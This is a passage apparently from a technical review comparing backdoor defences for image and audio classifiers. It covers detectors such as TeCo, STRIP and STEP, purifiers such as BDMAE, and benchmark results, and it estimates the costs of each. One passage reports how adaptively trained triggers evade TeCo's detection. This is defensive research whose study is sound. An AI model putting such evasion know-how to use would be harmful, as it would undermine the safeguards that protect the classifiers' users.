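| Februus | No | To set the threshold | To train the generator | Yes | GAN, trained for each kind of image | 1 | Class of the repaired image |
| BDMAE | No | No | No, if a suitable generator exists | No | Masked autoencoder | 46 | Class of the repaired image |
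| SampDetox | No | No | No, if a suitable generator exists | No | Diffusion model | 0 | Class of the rebuilt image |

One anomaly detector, Neural Cleanse, and one purifier, Februus, use ground-truth labels. STRIP also needs the model's probabilities.

The stage at which a method runs can also vary. BackdoorBench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, includes STRIP both as a filter for training data and as a filter for inputs to a trained model. An earlier version of their paper listed Februus among the defences that clean data before training, although Doan and colleagues designed it for a model already in use.

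### Detectors and purifiers with the same access

BDMAE can fairly be compared with TeCo, a detector that also uses only the predicted class (the hard label) and needs no clean data. Liu, Li and colleagues proposed TeCo in 2023 in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*.

TeCo damages the incoming image in 15 ways, such as by adding noise, and increases the severity of each kind of damage from 1 to 5. For each kind *k*, it records the severity *L*ₖ at which the predicted class first changes, or 6 if the class never changes. The score is the standard deviation of these numbers:

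*S* = √((1/*K*) Σₖ (*L*ₖ − *L̄*)²)

where *K* is 15 and *L̄* is the average severity. A clean image tends to lose its class at a similar severity whatever the damage. A trigger may withstand some kinds of damage completely and fail at once under others. With four kinds of damage, a clean image might give 3, 4, 3 and 4, for a score of 0.5, while a triggered one might give 1, 6, 6 and 1, for a score of 2.5. TeCo flags any image whose score is above a threshold.

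Liu and colleagues tested TeCo on five image datasets and four model architectures, with up to seven attacks, including some with faint or sample-specific triggers. The average AUROC was 0.943. The average F1 score was 0.939, but they calculated it with the best threshold for each test, which a defender without triggered images could not find. With a fixed threshold of 1, TeCo's average accuracy was about 79%, and its accuracy was 65% for convolutional networks on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

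They also trained models to respond to damage in the same way with and without the trigger. This sometimes ruined the attack. With a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, TeCo's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.67, but the attack success rate fell from 95% to 30%. The adaptation worked much better for an attack with faint, sample-specific triggers. TeCo's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.59, while the attack still succeeded 92% of the time and clean accuracy dropped by only about three points. The same adaptation failed on two other datasets, where TeCo's AUROC stayed above 0.91.

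In *BBCaL*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) criticise TeCo as slow and use only seven copies of each image, each noisier than the last. Their method flags an image if the predicted class changes almost immediately, which catches fragile triggers tailored to one image, or if it hardly changes at all, which catches robust triggers that work on any image. Across nine attacks, the average AUROC was 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on both German traffic signs and a subset of ImageNet.

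These papers also show that a defence's score in one study is a poor guide to its score in another. STRIP's AUROC against a patch trigger on CIFAR-10 was 0.98 in Hu and colleagues' tests but 0.79 in Liu and colleagues' tests with the same dataset and type of attack.

With equal access, detectors appear to cover more kinds of trigger than BDMAE. On CIFAR-10, TeCo's AUROC was 0.94 for a picture blended over the whole image and 0.92 for a slight warp. In Yu and colleagues' tests, BDMAE often failed to stop such attacks. A detector only has to detect a trigger's effect, whereas BDMAE has to find the trigger and remove it. But TeCo only gives a warning, and it needs up to 75 extra queries, compared with BDMAE's 46.

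Li and colleagues, who developed BDFirewall, would rule out both methods because extra queries cost money. They also object that detectors only discard suspicious inputs. SampDetox avoids both problems, but it greatly reduces clean accuracy and takes a lot of computing time.

### Anomaly detection with hard labels in audio

*STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines hard-label access with explicit anomaly detection for models that recognise speakers or spoken commands. It makes 26 altered copies of each recording. For 15 of them, it mixes in other people's speech, which should change the prediction unless a trigger dominates the recording. For the other 11, it adds noise, simulates a different room or makes similar changes that leave the words and the voice recognisable, which should not change the prediction unless they break a trigger.

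For each group of alterations, STEP trains an anomaly detector on the responses to clean recordings. It then combines the two anomaly scores, *s*_mix and *s*_distort:

*s* = β*s*_mix + (1 − β)*s*_distort, with β = (1/σ²_mix) / (1/σ²_mix + 1/σ²_distort)

The weights are inversely proportional to the variances σ², which come from clean recordings, so the steadier score counts for more. If the mixing score has a variance of 0.01 and the distortion score 0.03, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

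The next table shows why STEP needs both groups. It gives the AUROC on a speaker-recognition model for three of the seven attacks.

| Trigger | STRIP | Mixing only | Distortion only | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine tone | 99.97% | 99.84% | 89.52% | 99.97% |
| Emotional tone of voice | 76.56% | 56.61% | 94.37% | 97.65% |
| Echo of a particular room | 76.23% | 58.13% | 94.04% | 95.67% |

Over all seven attacks, STEP's average AUROC was 97.92%, compared with 90.39% for STRIP. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, STEP missed 4.54% of triggered recordings and wrongly flagged the same share of clean ones. The attackers had poisoned 20% of the training data, far more than in most tests of image models. With two other architectures and a different task, the average AUROC was about 92%.

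TeCo averaged 22.82% when Wang and colleagues adapted it to audio. A score that far below 50% means that clean recordings usually looked more suspicious than triggered ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the corruptions damaging ordinary speech more than they damage the triggers. However, they also describe TeCo as looking for unusually consistent predictions, while the original method flags inconsistent ones. If their version scored inputs in the wrong direction, reversing it would give about 77%.

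STEP is as black-box as BDMAE, and it is also clearly a form of anomaly detection. Unlike TeCo, it needs clean recordings, but they don't have to be labelled.

### What the shared benchmarks cover

BackdoorBench now implements 20 attacks and 32 defences, and its results cover 11,492 combinations of attack, defence and settings. It includes activation clustering, spectral signatures, Neural Cleanse, STRIP and TeCo. It does not include the purifiers Februus, BDMAE or SampDetox, and its public code page does not list them either. Wu and colleagues exclude methods that are hard to reproduce because they involve several steps or depend on other people's algorithms, which may explain the omission, since most purifiers rely on someone else's generator.

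*BackdoorBox* (2023), another toolbox, does offer both approaches. It includes spectral signatures, ShrinkPad and an autoencoder-based purifier, so researchers could use it to compare the two directly.

In the BackdoorBench results, the share of poisoned data affects defences differently. After activation clustering or spectral signatures, the attack success rate mostly rises with that share, because the filters miss more poisoned examples. After Neural Cleanse, the success rate first rises and then falls sharply. A comparison at a single poisoning rate can therefore favour either type of defence.

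Abad and colleagues come closer to comparing methods that act at different stages. They tested 16 defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and the full ImageNet-1K. These included spectral signatures, which cleans the training set, and SCALE-UP, which multiplies an image's pixel values and flags the image if the predicted class is unusually stable. The table gives their average results on CIFAR-100.

| Share of data poisoned | Spectral signatures: clean accuracy / attack success | SCALE-UP: clean accuracy / attack success |
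|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69.1% / 0.6% | 62.4% / 0.6% |
| 0.5% | 53.6% / 41.4% | 62.2% / 48.6% |
| 1% | 57.9% / 63.5% | 63.2% / 62.4% |
| 5% | 55.0% / 79.6% | 61.2% / 78.0% |
| 20% | 46.5% / 95.3% | 55.5% / 84.3% |

Neither defence works well here. For spectral signatures, a likely reason is that CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. If an attacker poisons 1% of the dataset and moves those images into one class, they make up half of that class. At 5% they make up 83%, which is too much for the outlier score to work. Stronger attacks at higher poisoning rates probably also explain part of the rise. The set of attacks also changes between rows, because one clean-label attack cannot use more images than its target class contains.

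Both methods in this table are anomaly detectors, and none of the 16 defences purifies images by repairing them with a generator. The tests therefore don't show whether clustering or purification works better against the same attack.

Most evaluations use the same few datasets and attacks. CIFAR-10 is the most common dataset, and the attacks usually add a visible patch to an image or blend another picture into it. None of the five most common attacks is newer than 2021. Abad and colleagues report that 73% of defences use MNIST or CIFAR-10, although their introduction and conclusion differ on whether these papers also use other datasets. Only about 20% of papers use ImageNet-1K, and 58% cover an attacker who knows about the defence.

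The defences generally do much worse on larger images. Of those that Abad and colleagues tested on ImageNet-1K, only Metasift kept the attack success rate at or below 1% and clean accuracy at or above 66%. The others left the backdoor active, destroyed the model's accuracy or failed to finish. BDMAE also reduced clean accuracy much more on ImageNet photographs than on CIFAR-10.

The defences also have trouble with clean-label attacks. One such attack, Narcissus, evaded many of the defences on CIFAR-100, and the defences that suppressed it most strongly reduced clean accuracy to less than 10%. Results also vary by chance. When Abad and colleagues repeated a test with a patch trigger ten times, the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences.

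### What a million inputs would cost

If a service classifies a million inputs and 100 of them carry a trigger, a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate rejects about 10,000 clean inputs. A purifier that lowers clean accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, as BDMAE did on CIFAR-10, adds about 6,000 errors. One that lowers it by 12.8 points, as BDMAE did on 100 ImageNet classes, adds about 128,000.

The number of refusals and errors also depends on the share of inputs that are triggered. The comparison assumes that each defence lets 1% of attacks succeed, roughly as STRIP and BDMAE did against simple triggers on small images. It also assumes that the better purifier puts another 8% of triggered inputs in some other wrong class and the worse one 25%, roughly as BDMAE did on the two datasets. The next table adds up the refusals and ordinary errors for two shares of triggered inputs.

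| Defence | 100 triggered inputs in a million | 100,000 triggered inputs in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, 1% false alarms | 10,098 refusals | 108,000 refusals |
| Purifier, 0.6-point loss | 6,007 errors | 13,400 errors |
| Purifier, 12.8-point loss | 128,012 errors | 140,200 errors |
| Successful attacks with any of the three | 1 | 1,000 |

The ranking depends on how harmful a refusal is compared with an ordinary error. With 100 triggered inputs, the filter does less harm than the better purifier if a refusal is less than 0.59 times as harmful as an error. This is plausible for a face-recognition door with a guard nearby, but not for a car that has to recognise a sign. The filter does less harm than the worse purifier unless a refusal is more than about 12.7 times as harmful as an error.

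Purification compares better as the share of triggered inputs rises, because a filter refuses nearly all of them while a purifier returns the right class for most. If a refusal counts as 0.3 of an error, the filter does less harm than the better purifier until about 1.4% of inputs carry triggers. This assumes that someone needs an answer for the triggered inputs. If they are all an attacker's own attempts to log in, refusing them harms nobody. With 100,000 such attempts, the filter's only harm is refusing honest users 9,000 times, which is less than the better purifier's 13,400 errors even if a refusal counts as a full error.

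Using no defence can do less harm than using any of these. With 100 triggered inputs, the better purifier prevents 99 attacks but causes 6,007 errors, so it is worthwhile only if a successful attack does at least 61 times as much harm as an ordinary error. The threshold is 102 times for the filter, if a refusal is as harmful as an error, and about 1,290 times for the worse purifier. The harm from misreading a stop sign or admitting a stranger to a building could easily exceed these thresholds, but the harm from mislabelling a holiday photograph would not.

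A false-alarm rate of 1% is an optimistic assumption for a filter that sees only hard labels. If clean and triggered inputs had normally distributed scores with equal spread, a filter with TeCo's average AUROC of 0.943 would catch only about 46% of triggered inputs at that rate. Hu and colleagues report a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 1.00 for a patch trigger on CIFAR-10. Several rival methods have a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50, which suggests that about half of the test images carried triggers. If so, the method wrongly flagged about 17.6% of clean images. At that rate, a million inputs containing 100 triggered ones would produce about 176,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in 1,700 would be real.

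Activation clustering adds no refusals or queries once the company has retrained the model. If it removes the backdoor, its main remaining drawback is any accuracy lost along with the deleted data. BaDLoss, another defence that cleans the training set, lost 3.4 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, which would mean 34,000 additional errors in a million. If clustering misses the poison, all 100 attacks may succeed. If a successful attack does as much harm as 1,000 errors and clustering loses no accuracy, clustering does less expected harm than the better purifier as long as the chance that the backdoor survives is below about 7%. The chance may be well below that for a visible patch with false labels, but the tests with faint triggers suggest that it can be close to 100%.

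Cleaning the data once also takes less computing time if the model processes enough inputs. At the speeds reported for each method, which were measured on different hardware and images, a million inputs would take STRIP 1.7 hours, BDMAE 58 hours and SampDetox 141 days. Li and colleagues put the slowdown from SampDetox at more than 1,000 times the model's normal inference time. Activation clustering needs at least one extra training run. If the extra training takes ten hours, activation clustering uses less total computing time than BDMAE after about 171,000 inputs and less than STRIP after about 5.9 million.
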